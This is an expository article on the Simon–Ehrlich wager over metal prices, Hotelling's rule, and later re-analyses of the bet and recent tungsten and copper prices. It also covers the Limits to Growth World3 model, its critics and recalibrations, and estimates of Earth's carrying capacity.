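The Earth contains only so much copper, but Simon argued that nobody can say how much of it counts as available. In a passage from the book's second edition, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2012), he pointed out that the amounts in low concentrations, such as on the sea bed, are enormous compared with what companies count as reserves. He also wrote that "we constantly create new supplies of resources" by finding them where experts thought there were none, as with oil in Texas. People also want copper for what it does, such as carrying telephone calls, which glass fibre can do too.

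Copper is finite, but the cost of extracting the next tonne matters much more than the number of tonnes in the Earth's crust, which is why Simon was willing to bet on prices. He knew that price is an imperfect measure of scarcity. A cartel can raise the price of something that is no scarcer than before, as OPEC did with oil in 1973, so he thought one should sometimes look at production costs as well.

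### Hotelling's rule

In 1931 Harold Hotelling worked out how the price of a resource should behave if the stock really is fixed. The owner of a mine can sell a tonne of ore now and invest the profit at an interest rate r, or leave the ore in the ground and sell it later. She will wait only if she expects the profit on that tonne to grow at least as fast as r. If owners expect slower growth, they all sell now, and today's price drops until waiting is worthwhile again. If they expect faster growth, they hold their ore back and today's price rises. The market settles when the expected profit per tonne grows at exactly the rate of interest:

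p(t) = c + (p₀ − c) · (1 + r)^t

Here p₀ is today's price, p(t) is the price t years from now, and c is the cost of mining a tonne.

The profit may be only a small part of the price. Suppose ore sells for $100 a tonne and costs $90 to mine, and the interest rate is 5%. After ten years the profit has grown from $10 to about $16, so the price has risen only to $106. If better machinery cuts the cost of mining by 1% a year, the price instead falls to about $98 after ten years, returns to $100 after twenty, and reaches $169 after fifty.

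In this example, the stock is fixed and every owner knows it, yet someone who bet that the price would be lower in ten years would win. A ten-year bet on prices is therefore a weak test of whether a resource is running out, even if nothing unexpected happens.

### The terms and the result

Simon made his challenge in the journal *Social Science Quarterly*. He offered to stake $10,000 that the cost of "non-government-controlled raw materials" would not rise in the long run, and let his opponent choose the materials and the date. Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, though for only $1,000. Prices had soared in the 1970s, so they had some reason for confidence. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later, Simon would pay the difference if the basket's price had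 risen after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price had fallen.

Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as a short sale, the deal investors make when they expect something to lose value. Simon took the riskier side because there was no limit to what he could lose, while Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000 in 1980 money, if the metals became worthless.

| Metal | Price change after inflation, 1980–90 | What $200 worth became, in 1980 dollars |
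|---|---|---|
| Copper | −18.5% | $163 |
| Chromium | −40% | $120 |
| Nickel | −3.5% | $193 |
| Tin | −72% | $56 |
| Tungsten | −57% | $86 |
| Basket | −38% | $618 |

Sources disagree about how much the basket's price fell. In Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Hannah Ritchie writes that the $1,000 basket dropped by $576, which would be a fall of 58%. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, put the fall at 36%.

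The two figures agree if the cheque was in 1990 dollars, as it almost certainly was. Consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so metal that cost $1,000 in 1980 had to be worth about $1,580 in 1990 to keep up. It was worth about $1,004, and Ehrlich paid the difference. In 1980 dollars, $576 is 576/1.58, or $365, which is a fall of 36%. This is close to the 38% in the table, and the small gap probably comes from slightly different price quotations. Ritchie's own results by metal can't average 58% either, since she finds that copper fell by about 20% and nickel and chromium only slightly. (She uses average prices for the whole year, which may be why her figure for chromium is so much smaller.)

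Before adjusting for inflation, tin had lost more than half its price, and the basket kept its value only because copper and nickel had gone up. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski 2010) repeats a common error in stating that all five metals had become cheaper even before the adjustment. If they had, the basket would have been worth less than $1,000 in 1990.

Ehrlich sent the cheque with a sheet of metal prices and no note, according to *The Bet*, Weeks's (2014) review of Paul Sabin's history of the wager.

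Tin and tungsten account for about two thirds of the loss, and politics had a lot to do with both. The International Tin Council, a group of governments, had been propping up the price of tin until the council ran out of money in October 1985. Tungsten became cheap largely because China began to export much more of it. Simon's original offer had excluded materials that governments controlled, and it is doubtful that tin and tungsten met that condition.

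### Was Simon lucky?

Kiel and colleagues re-ran the bet for every starting year since 1900 for which they had data. Each time, they calculated how the inflation-adjusted value of equal dollar amounts of the five metals would have changed after ten years, and they repeated this for 25-year periods. Emmett and Grabowski also ran a simulation, which generates many random decades of price changes and counts how many each side wins. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, reports the simulation's result. Ritchie compared prices only at the start and end of each calendar decade, and counted every metal as a separate bet.

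| Re-run | Method | Bets Ehrlich wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Basket, 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Basket, 84 periods of 25 years, 1900–2008 | 59.5% |
| Emmett and Grabowski | Basket, simulated decades | 63% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, by calendar decade since 1900 | About half |

The difference between roughly 60% and a half comes partly from how the bet pays out. In a bet on two metals, with $200 on each and each price equally likely to double or halve, Ehrlich would win three times out of four. He would win if both prices doubled, and also if one doubled and the other halved, because he would gain $200 on the first and lose only $100 on the second. Ritchie's method removes this advantage by scoring each metal separately. Some of Ehrlich's lead in the other re-runs is probably an effect of betting on a basket rather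 than evidence that metals were getting scarcer.

Kiel and colleagues' data end in 2008, at the top of a boom caused by China's rapid industrialisation, and the ten years to 2008 were the best for Ehrlich in their record. Their 99 periods also overlap heavily, since 1950–60 and 1951–61 share nine years, so they contain only about ten separate decades of evidence. The simulation doesn't add much, because it has to be based on the same past prices.

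Kiel and colleagues conclude that it is better to be lucky than good. They are right that Simon was lucky, since 1980–90 was one of the 15 worst ten-year periods for Ehrlich. But their figures give little support to the idea that metals become steadily more expensive. Ehrlich's average gain over ten years was 12.8%. A steady trend at that rate would have given him about 35% over 25 years, but he gained only 15%. Prices seem to have fluctuated a great deal with little overall change.

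Ritchie reaches much the same view from the prices. After inflation, the five metals cost about as much in recent years as in 1900, with chromium a possible exception. Meanwhile, the world's yearly output grew 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. She cites a study by Martin Stuermer that found basically no trend in mineral prices since 1840.

The broadest series, by the economic historian David Jacks, covers 42 commodities. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, uses it to show that Simon would also have won a bet on all 42 in the 1980s, and again in the 1990s. The index was still lower in 2024 than in 1980. But Jacks finds a modest upward trend since 1950, and of the four metals from the bet that his data include, only copper and nickel were cheaper in 2024 than in 1900.

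Even whether a metal's price has stayed flat depends on how one adjusts for inflation. Consumer price indexes probably overstate inflation, because they are slow to include new goods and improvements in quality. If the index has overstated it by half a percentage point a year, a metal whose adjusted price looks flat from 1900 to 2020 has actually become about 80% more expensive.

The result looks much better for Simon if one measures prices in working time. Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* compares the metals' prices with the pay of American blue-collar workers, and finds that the amount of metal an hour's work could buy rose by an average of 546% between 1900 and 2022. This is a fair measure of how easily people can afford metal but a weaker one of scarcity, because wages have risen faster than most prices, whether or not the goods were running out.

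Ehrlich expected growing demand to make metals steadily more expensive, which is hard to reconcile with a price that stays flat while output rises 40-fold. Simon's boldest claim was that shortages leave a resource cheaper than before. This holds up well when prices are measured relative to wages, but inflation-adjusted prices offer little support for it.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Metal prices have recently moved in Ehrlich's direction. The table compares the prices of September 1980, in 2025 dollars, with recent ones.

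| Metal | 1980 price per pound, in 2025 dollars | Recent price per pound | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | $4.00 | $6.70 (September 2026) | about +60% |
| Chromium metal | $15.24 | $5.90 (2025) | −61% |
| Nickel | $12.30 | $6.90 (2025) | −44% |
| Tin | $34.07 | $19.33 (December 2025) | −43% |
| Tungsten | about $57 | about $170 (October 2026) | roughly tripled |

On these figures Ehrlich would now be ahead, but only because of tungsten. The other four metals together are worth about a fifth less than in 1980. (Jacks's data show chromium dearer in 2024 than in 1980, presumably because he tracks a different form of it.)

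China mines 79% of the world's tungsten, which is used mainly in hard cutting tools. In February 2025 the Chinese government imposed export controls. Saloum (2026) reports in *Tungsten*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, that the price of concentrated ore in Rotterdam rose in 2025 from $266 to $551 per metric ton unit, which contains about 8 kilograms of the metal. China Money Network's *China’s Tungsten Export Restrictions Impact Global Industry* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the price had risen from under $500 to more than $3,000, evidently for the same unit.

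Chinese restrictions, rather than geological scarcity, have now pushed up the price of tungsten. Known reserves would last about 55 years at the present rate of mining, and China holds more than half of them. In the 1980s, when Simon won the bet, Chinese exports pushed the price down.

Miners have begun to respond as Simon would have expected. A new tungsten mine in Kazakhstan produced 2,400 tonnes in 2025, and companies are reviving mines in Spain, Portugal and Australia. Substitutes are less promising because, according to Saloum, most only reduce the amount of tungsten in a tool.

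Copper is a better case for Ehrlich. It reached a record $14,779 a tonne on 8 September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Copper Prices Soar to New Record Amid Supply, US Tariff Concerns* (2026). Ageing mines are struggling to meet demand from data centres and power grids. But Prokerala's *Copper hits record high above $14,500 on US tariff fears* (2026) attributes the latest jump more to traders moving metal into the United States before possible tariffs. World stocks were still fairly high, though concentrated in America.

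The International Energy Agency nevertheless expects a lasting copper shortfall. In the *Executive summary* (2026) of its yearly minerals report, planned mines leave supply 25% below projected demand in 2035. The gap was 30% a year earlier, and it shrank because new projects in Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo moved forward. These projections assume that nobody builds more mines than are already planned and that buyers don't cut back, so high prices should shrink the gap further. But opening a large copper mine can take well over a decade, so prices could stay high for a long time before Simon's mechanism has its full effect.

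Stewart (2026) reports in *Nickel* that the price of nickel, by contrast, fell 11% in 2025, and that supply has exceeded demand every year since 2022. Indonesia now mines two thirds of the world's nickel, and some Australian mines closed because they could not compete. The World Bank's *Metal prices surge as supply pressures intensify* (2026) forecast that metal prices overall would reach a record in 2026 and drop by 7% in 2027.

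### Resources without a price

Losing the bet did not change Ehrlich's mind. In a remark that the environmental scientist Donella Meadows quotes, he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, but called that a minor point. He worried most about the planet's declining capacity to absorb the damage people do to it.

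The joke doesn't work very well for metals, because owners who expected ore to run out would hold theirs back, and the price would rise long before the ore was gone. They can misjudge how much is left, but they have a strong reason to find out.

Ehrlich's worry about the planet is much better founded, because Hotelling's rule applies only to resources that someone owns. A trawler captain who leaves cod in the sea to breed can't sell them next year, since another boat will have caught them. Every captain therefore fishes as hard as the market allows, and the large catches keep cod cheap while the stock shrinks. Off Newfoundland this went on until the cod collapsed and the Canadian government closed the fishery in July 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work. Even then, the price of cod reflected little of the loss, because shoppers could buy other fish.

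The atmosphere is an even harder case because most people who release carbon dioxide pay nothing for it, so for them there is no price that could rise. Low metal prices can even hide environmental damage, since the price of copper doesn't normally include the harm from the fuel miners burn or the rivers they pollute.

### The rematch

Simon offered to bet again, for up to $20,000, on any resources Ehrlich chose, but Ehrlich declined. In May 1995 Simon widened the offer in the *San Francisco Chronicle*, challenging environmentalists to bet that "any trend pertaining to material human welfare" would get worse. Ehrlich and the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider replied within days, The Scientist's *Notebook* reported. They offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends worsening over ten years.

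Their predictions included warmer years, more carbon dioxide in the air, less cropland, firewood and fish per person, less tropical forest, fewer species, more deaths from AIDS, falling sperm counts and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity. The economist Bryan Caplan notes in *Truth Serum*, on Bet On It, that Ehrlich's usual hyperbole was missing, and takes this as evidence that betting makes people more careful.

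Simon refused, saying that he did not offer to bet on "particular physical conditions". He compared his position to predicting that Olympic athletes would do better, while Ehrlich and Schneider wanted to bet on the state of the track or the weather. He wanted to bet on direct measures of how people live, which he thought would improve even if some physical conditions got worse.

Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out what would have happened if Simon had accepted Ehrlich and Schneider's bet. Among the trends that can be measured well enough, or estimated from something similar, most went their way in the first decade, and Simon would have lost 11 of the 15. He would have been unlucky with the starting point for temperature, as Ehrlich had been with 1980 for metal prices. Their bet would have compared 2002–04 with 1992–94, and haze from a volcanic eruption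 in the Philippines had cooled the world in 1992 and 1993. But the world has since warmed by far more than that, so a different starting point would only have delayed his loss on temperature.

His objection was reasonable for some of the trends. Farmers who get more grain from each field need less cropland per person, and families who switch to gas stoves need less firewood, so both declines can go with better lives. The objection was much weaker for trends such as deaths from AIDS, which are plainly a matter of human welfare and roughly doubled between 1994 and 2004. In a 1996 article quoted on the climate history site All Our Yesterdays, Schneider complained that Simon was behaving as though damage to the ozone layer had nothing to do with welfare. Still, a win on carbon dioxide would not have settled the argument, because Simon could have agreed that the gas was accumulating and denied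 that it would make people worse off. The real disagreement was over that effect on people, and none of the 15 bets covered it.

Simon did find another opponent, on a subject closer to that of the first bet. In 1996 he bet David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University, $1,000 that the inflation-adjusted price of timber would be lower in five years. By 1997 Simon expected the price to stay above its 1996 level, so he paid early.

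## The Limits to Growth and its computer model

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) treated shortages of minerals, food and clean air as parts of a single system, whereas Simon and Ehrlich argued about resources one at a time. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and scientists. They built a computer model, World3, that simulated the world from 1900 to 2100. In most of their runs, population and industry grew beyond what the planet could support and then collapsed, and removing one limit only let growth continue until it reached another.

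*The Limits to Growth* sold millions of copies. Economists attacked it at once, and researchers are still fitting its model to new data. A 2023 refit put the collapse between 2024 and 2030, so researchers can now start checking that forecast.

### How World3 works

World3 has five sectors: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. It does not distinguish between countries, and it combines all fuels and minerals into one stock and all long-lived pollutants into another. The program starts from values for 1900, works out how each quantity affects the others, moves forward a short step in time and repeats.

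Two reinforcing loops drive growth in World3. People have children, who grow up and have children of their own. Factories make goods, and some of those goods are machines for more factories. Each loop produces exponential growth if nothing opposes it, so the model extends Malthus's assumption about population growth to industry.

In the model, the limits act through feedback loops that counter growth. When the population outgrows the food supply, people eat less and more of them die. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. As miners use up the rich ores, extraction takes a larger share of industry's machines, leaving fewer for other production.

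World3 is less crudely Malthusian than its reputation suggests, because families in the model want fewer children as incomes rise. But that change takes a generation or two, one of several delays that make growth end in collapse instead of levelling off smoothly. Babies take about 15 years to reach childbearing age, so a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having only two children. Some pollutants take 20 years to pass through the food chain and make people ill. As in Hutchinson's delayed version of the logistic equation, a delay does little harm when growth is slow but a lot when it is fast.

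### From collapse to a stable world

The standard run assumes that the world keeps working as it did between 1900 and 1970, and that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. The collapse happens because extracting resources takes more and more effort. In World3, yearly industrial output equals a third of the capital not used for extraction, and about a fourteenth of all capital wears out each year. The table uses the settings from the team's 1974 technical account of the model.

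| Resources left | Capital busy with extraction | Yearly output per 100 units of capital | Share of output needed to replace worn-out capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | 32 | 23% |
| 40% | 20% | 27 | 27% |
| 30% | 50% | 17 | 43% |
| 20% | 70% | 10 | 71% |

Consumers, farms and hospitals all need a share of the same output. Once industry can no longer replace worn-out machines, capital shrinks. Farms then get less fertiliser and clinics fewer supplies. Population keeps rising for some years after industry peaks, and then hunger and poor medical care push up the death rate.

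*The Limits to Growth* next doubled the stock of resources in its model. By the exhaustion formula used earlier for coal, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years if use grows by 4% a year, and a 500-year supply lasts 76. The extra years let industry grow further, and its waste overwhelms the natural processes that break pollutants down. Pollution then cuts harvests and raises the death rate. Further runs added one remedy after another, most of them starting in 1975.

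| Remedies | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None (the standard run) | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and a quarter of the resource use per unit of output | Pollution |
| The same, plus a quarter of the pollution per unit of output | Food shortage, as farmland runs out |
| The same, plus doubled crop yields | Pollution |
| The same, with reliable birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, a decade or two later |
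| All of these together | Eroded soil, depleted resources and pollution, before 2100 |

World3 avoids collapse only when policies deliberately stop growth. In the stabilised run, births equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 industry builds only enough machines to replace the old ones. The run also includes recycling, pollution control, soil protection, longer-lasting machines and a shift in spending from goods towards food, health and education. Average income settles at about $1,800 a head, three times the world average at the time and about half the American average. When a similar set of policies starts in 2000 instead of 1975, shortages return before 2100.

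In World3, holding only population constant did not stop resources from running out, because income per head then grew faster. This result contradicts Ehrlich, who put population control first.

According to *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), every scenario without a collapse depends on coordinated global control of population, capital and pollution. This is a fair description of the model, and the result comes partly from the model's design. World3 does not represent how millions of firms and families could notice a shortage and adapt without a plan.

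### What the authors claimed

*The Limits to Growth* insists that none of its runs is a prediction. It leaves the vertical scales off its graphs and keeps the dates vague to show only how the system tends to behave. It compares this to throwing a ball in the air, where anyone can say that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but saying where and when it will land takes far more information. It also says the model holds only until growth stops, since people would surely change their habits in a collapse.

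Many defenders of the book quote these passages against critics who treat the standard run as a failed forecast. But the book also makes the stronger claims that, without a major change in the system, growth of population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century", and that the most probable result is a sudden and uncontrollable decline. These are forecasts with a deadline and a condition, but they have no numerical probability, and the condition is loose enough that almost any reform since 1972 could be used to excuse a failed forecast.

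### The economists' objections

World3 has no prices. Resources take more effort to extract as they become scarcer, but nobody in the model responds by using less. In *Is the End of the World at Hand?* (1973), Robert Solow, an economist who also worked at MIT, called the lack of prices the most glaring defect of such models. He expected rising prices to make industry get more out of each ton of material, much as Simon later argued. He agreed that markets produce too much pollution, but thought governments could correct this with rules or charges.

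The treatment of technology is a more basic problem. Each remedy in the table is a one-time improvement, which exponential growth was bound to outpace. If resource use per unit of output is cut to a quarter, an economy growing by 4% a year brings total use back to its original level in 35 years. If resource use per unit of output instead fell by 4% every year, total use would never rise. *The Limits to Growth* did not test continuing improvements of this kind.

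One way to check a model like World3 is to start it at an earlier date. According to eoinaldo's 2026 essay *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, World3 predicts a collapse about a century after the start date when it starts in 1600 or 1800. If so, the model would have forecast disaster for people who were about to become much richer, because it leaves out most of what made them richer.

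The Yale economist William Nordhaus made the best-known attack in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (1973), complaining that the model's relationships came from its creator's judgement and not from data. The chemist Ugo Bardi points out that Nordhaus's direct target was an earlier model by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester, on which World3 drew, though the criticism covered both. Forrester and his colleagues Low and Mass objected in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974) that Nordhaus had tested one relationship in isolation against countries that differed in many ways at once.

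Nordhaus returned to the subject when three of the four authors published a sequel, *Beyond the Limits*. In *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992), he set out a model small enough to follow by hand. Workers account for 60% of production, machines for 20%, and land and natural resources for 10% each. Land is fixed, the number of workers grows at a rate n, and the use of resources shrinks at a rate m as the stock runs down. Machines grow in step with output. If technology raises productivity at a rate a, output per person grows at

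g = (a − 0.2n − 0.1m) / 0.8

Nordhaus set n at 1% a year and m at 0.5%. With no technical progress, people get poorer by about 0.3% a year, much as in World3. With progress of 1% a year, they get richer by about 0.9%. Progress of only 0.25% a year is enough to keep them from getting poorer, and rich countries had historically managed between 1% and 2%.

*The Limits to Growth* argued that changing World3's numbers shifts the date of a collapse but not the pattern. This is true of the numbers the modelers changed, such as the size of the resource stock. But adding steady technical progress changes the pattern itself, which is the strongest evidence that World3's results depend on its assumptions. On the day of the book's launch, Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, of the research institute Resources for the Future, called the results "very sensitive" to uncertain assumptions in a newspaper review,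 which Resources' *Limits to Growth Debate* quotes.

Nordhaus's formula also has a weakness, because it assumes that labour and machines can always replace land and resources. If each unit of output needs some minimum amount of oil, output must shrink along with the oil unless technology keeps reducing that minimum. He listed four conditions that would each end growth if technology did not improve: an essential resource that runs out, essential land, a population that grows whenever incomes rise, and a pollutant that builds up to a catastrophic level. He wrote that World3 meets all four, though this is a little unfair on population, because families in the model have fewer children as they get richer. He also conceded that a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it." In his view, the dispute has to be settled by measuring how fast technology improves and how easily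 one input replaces another.

To illustrate the fourth condition, Nordhaus supposed that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would be catastrophic and that nobody could reduce emissions per unit of output. Under those assumptions, the world could safely emit about 7.5 billion tons of carbon a year, a quarter more than it did in 1992. Fossil fuels now release about 10 billion. Nordhaus stressed that nobody had shown his assumptions to be realistic. Emissions per unit of output have since fallen, but not by enough to keep total emissions from rising.

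He then estimated that more expensive fuel, minerals and land, along with pollution and global warming, would reduce annual growth by about 0.31 percentage points between 1980 and 2050, with energy accounting for half of the reduction. Income per head in rich countries would grow by 1.3% a year instead of 1.6%. The estimate excludes deforestation and the loss of species. The economist Martin Weitzman commented that the true cost of environmental damage might be two or three times what people spend on preventing it, though he doubted that this would overturn the conclusion.

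### Comparing World3 with the record

Some parts of the model have done badly. Nordhaus reports that in the main scenario of *Beyond the Limits*, food per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40% over the next three decades. Actual food per person has instead risen by more than a tenth. Extraction also became ever more laborious in the model, which Nordhaus checked for the United States. Between 1973 and 1989, output per hour rose by 4.3% a year in iron mining, 6% in copper and 3.4% in coal, compared with 0.7% in business as a whole. Only oil and gas followed World3's projection, with output per hour falling by 3.5% a year.

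Critics have sometimes exaggerated the book's failed predictions. Robert Stavins, in a published comment on Nordhaus's paper, wrote that by the book's estimates gold, silver, mercury, zinc and lead should all have run out by 1992. Those dates came from a table of how long known reserves would last, and the same table gave much later dates for reserves five times as large. The model's standard run assumed a 250-year supply of resources.

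Several researchers have instead compared whole scenarios with the data. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, did so in 2008 and 2012. Gaya Herrington did the same in 2021 with the 2004 version of the model, in work she began as a master's student at Harvard. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, explains that she chose four scenarios: the standard run, the run with doubled resources, the stabilised world, and "comprehensive technology", in which rapid innovation prevents an outright collapse but becomes so expensive that living standards dip. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, made another comparison before refitting the model.

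| Comparison | Data up to | Version of World3 | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, 2008 | 2000 | 1972 | Standard run |
| Turner, 2012 | about 2010 | 1972 | Standard run |
| Herrington, 2021 | 2019 | 2004 | Doubled resources and comprehensive technology, about equally |
| Nebel and colleagues, 2023 | about 2020 | 2004 | Standard run, narrowly ahead of doubled resources |

In *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (Club of Rome, 2021), Herrington describes comparing four scenarios with data on ten indicators, including births, deaths, food, industrial output and pollution. She measured how far each scenario's values and rates of change were from the data. All four scenarios came fairly close. The stabilised world fitted worst, unsurprisingly, since no government adopted its policies. She concluded that growth would probably halt within two decades, but that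 the data could not show whether a collapse would follow.

Herrington also wrote that she knew of no other model that had forecast so accurately over several decades. But a straight-line projection of the growth of 1970 would also have done quite well, because population and industry have grown fairly smoothly since then.

### The 2023 refit

Nebel and colleagues went beyond comparing scenarios and used a computer program to fit the model to data. They chose 35 settings to adjust and eight data series to match, mostly covering the last 50 years. The program tried 60 values for one setting, kept the one that brought the model closest to the data, and moved on to the next. It repeated this cycle through all the settings until further rounds brought little improvement.

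For each series, they divided the typical gap between model and data by the average of the data. Five series use different units from the model, so for those they compared yearly growth rates instead of levels.

| Series | Compared by | Error in the standard run | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Level | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | Growth | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | Growth | 1.06 | 1.11 |
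| Pollution | Growth | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Non-renewable resources | Growth | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Services per person | Growth | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Human welfare | Level | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Ecological footprint | Level | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Total, with better data counting for more | | 0.3318 | 0.2719 |

The total error fell by 18%, which is modest for a fit with 35 adjustable settings. The fit got worse for food, resources and human welfare. An error of 1.11 for food means the model typically missed the yearly growth rate by more than the average growth rate. The data are also rough stand-ins, with carbon dioxide representing all pollution, fossil fuels all resources, and an education index all services.

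Some of the fitted settings make little sense. The share of working-age people who have or want a job came out at 1.02, although it cannot exceed 1. The largest reported change was in the lifetime of industrial machines, which rose from 2 years to 15, but the 2 is probably a mistake in the table or the program. The model's 1974 account gives 14 years, and with a lifetime of 2 years, half of all capital would wear out each year, more than World3's industry could replace. If so, this setting hardly changed.

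The fitted model still collapses, again because of resource depletion. Industrial output peaks at about the present, and the researchers place the collapse between 2024 and 2030. The size of the resource stock therefore matters more than any other setting, but the data barely determine it. A search that began with the standard run's stock ended slightly below that figure, while one that began with twice as much ended 30% above the standard figure, with a slightly smaller total error.

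Nebel and colleagues saw possible signs of a turning point in the data. Human welfare fell from 2019, the world's death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964, and education declined in 2021. They mentioned the pandemic as a source of uncertainty, and it is by far the more likely explanation. Life expectancy and the United Nations' Human Development Index have since passed their 2019 levels.

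World industrial output has not collapsed either. It grew by roughly 2 to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025. The figures for 2026 are incomplete and will be hard to interpret, because a fall could be due to lost oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. The forecast period runs until 2030, so the refit could still be right about the period, but it was wrong about the peak.

Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, is sympathetic but concedes the same point. Warm reproduced the 2023 results and found that they implied a significant slump by 2025, which had not happened. He blamed data from the pandemic years and adjusted the model again, this time to match world motor vehicle production. The adjustment raised the resource stock from 1.3 trillion tons to 1.55 trillion and again put the industrial peak at about the present.

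Warm supports the new figure with Hubbert's straight-line method, which gives 1.55 trillion tons of fossil fuel for the world without China. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because his vehicle figures include China. He also admits that vehicle production could still fit any of three different resource stocks, depending on what happens between 2026 and 2028. By his account, industry peaked in about 2010 in the 1972 standard run and in about 2018 in the 1974 version. Each revision may have been reasonable, but if modellers add resources whenever the slump fails to arrive, no data can count against the model.

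### Why a good fit proves little

World3's scenarios nearly coincide until growth begins to slow, and most of the data come from before that point. Suppose one quantity grows steadily by 3% a year, while another starts at the same size and follows the logistic equation towards a ceiling 20 times its starting size. After 30 years the second is only 7% smaller than the first. After 100 years it is about half as large. A researcher with 30 years of data and rough measurements could not tell which curve the world was following. A curve that will later overshoot and crash can also look much the same as either.

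Several of the scenarios that Herrington compared with data diverge clearly only after 2020. Of the two that fit best, one ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline. The 1960 doomsday equation also stayed close to the actual population for three decades, although the growth rate it predicted was wrong within eight years.

More years of data will help test World3, but population and income are poor early signs of collapse. In the standard run, collapse comes from the rising share of capital that resource extraction needs, and that rise should show up well before living standards fall. Extraction takes half of all industrial capital by the time 30% of the resources are left, and the actual share today is far lower. The equivalent test for pollution is whether harvests and life expectancy are falling worldwide, and so far they are not. A warming climate could change that, so the doubled-resources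 scenario, in which pollution causes the collapse, is harder to dismiss than the standard run.

Even if World3 fit past data perfectly, that would not establish what happens after its curves peak. Nebel and colleagues say that the relationships in the model hold only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganise their economies in a collapse. *The Limits to Growth* made much the same point in 1972. World3 is therefore least reliable in projecting collapse, the result that made it famous.

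### Later models of collapse

Some later modellers have made the model much smaller. Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, doubt that anyone could set World3's many parameters realistically. They extend HANDY, a model from about a decade ago in which a society can collapse either because it uses up nature or because a rich elite takes so much that the workers starve. In their version, which has a single class, permanent environmental damage always makes the population collapse, but a society can survive damage that nature can repair, and often does even if it acts late.

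Small models are easier to understand, but they can fit events that never happened. Badoual and colleagues describe a two-variable model that economists built to account for the supposed collapse of Easter Island's population in the 1600s. The model reproduces the collapse neatly, but recent research has shown that the story of the collapse was wrong.

Earth4All, a model released in 2022 for the book's fiftieth anniversary, adds detail by dividing the world into regions and including inequality and social tension. In its pessimistic scenario, "Too Little Too Late", climate damage and social tension increase and well-being slowly declines, without the sharp falls of the standard run.

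## Estimates of how many people the Earth can support

The World3 model included limits on food, resources and pollution, but did not produce a single carrying capacity for the planet. People have been estimating that number for more than three centuries, and their answers range from less than one billion to more than one trillion. In 2026 a group that included Paul Ehrlich put the sustainable population at about 2.5 billion, less than a third of the people now alive.

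### Why the answers differ

Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, the Dutch pioneer of the microscope, made the earliest known estimate in 1679. He reckoned that Holland had about a million people and that the inhabited part of the world was 13,385 times as large, so the Earth could hold at most 13.4 billion if all the inhabited part were as crowded as Holland.

In 1995 Joel Cohen collected 66 estimates of how many people the Earth can support. Cohen (2024) notes in *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?* that half of them lie between 4 and 16 billion, and that they spread further apart over time. By contrast, measurements of a constant of nature should converge as methods improve. Cohen thinks some estimates were more political than scientific, with high figures meant to show that population growth is no problem and low ones that there are already too many people.

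One common method divides the most food the world could grow by the least that one person needs. Cohen (2017), in *How many people can the Earth support?*, shows how much the result depends on diet. The world grew about 2.5 billion tonnes of cereals a year when he wrote. A kilogram contains roughly 3,500 kilocalories and a person needs 2,000 to 2,500 a day, so the harvest held enough energy for 10 to 12 billion people. But people ate only 43% of it, animals ate 36%, and the rest went mainly to industry. That 43% would have fed only 4 or 5 billion people. Cohen also rejects the assumption that food limits population, since population often grows fastest in the poor countries that have the least food.

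Estimates also depend on the standard of living. *We know how many people the earth can support* (Tucker, 2020) puts the limit at 3 billion people living as people in industrial countries do. A 2018 study in *Nature Sustainability* put it at 7 billion at subsistence levels of consumption, according to Erraticus' *Earth's Carrying Capacity for Human Life Is More Than You Think* (2018).

Estimates also depend on the time horizon. Cohen points out that the world will have plenty of oil for the next five years but very probably not for the next five hundred. He also supposes that the Earth could support only a billion people during an ice age. Anyone estimating how many people the Earth could support literally indefinitely would then have to choose between a population that stays at one billion and one that rises to eight billion in warm periods and shrinks in cold ones.

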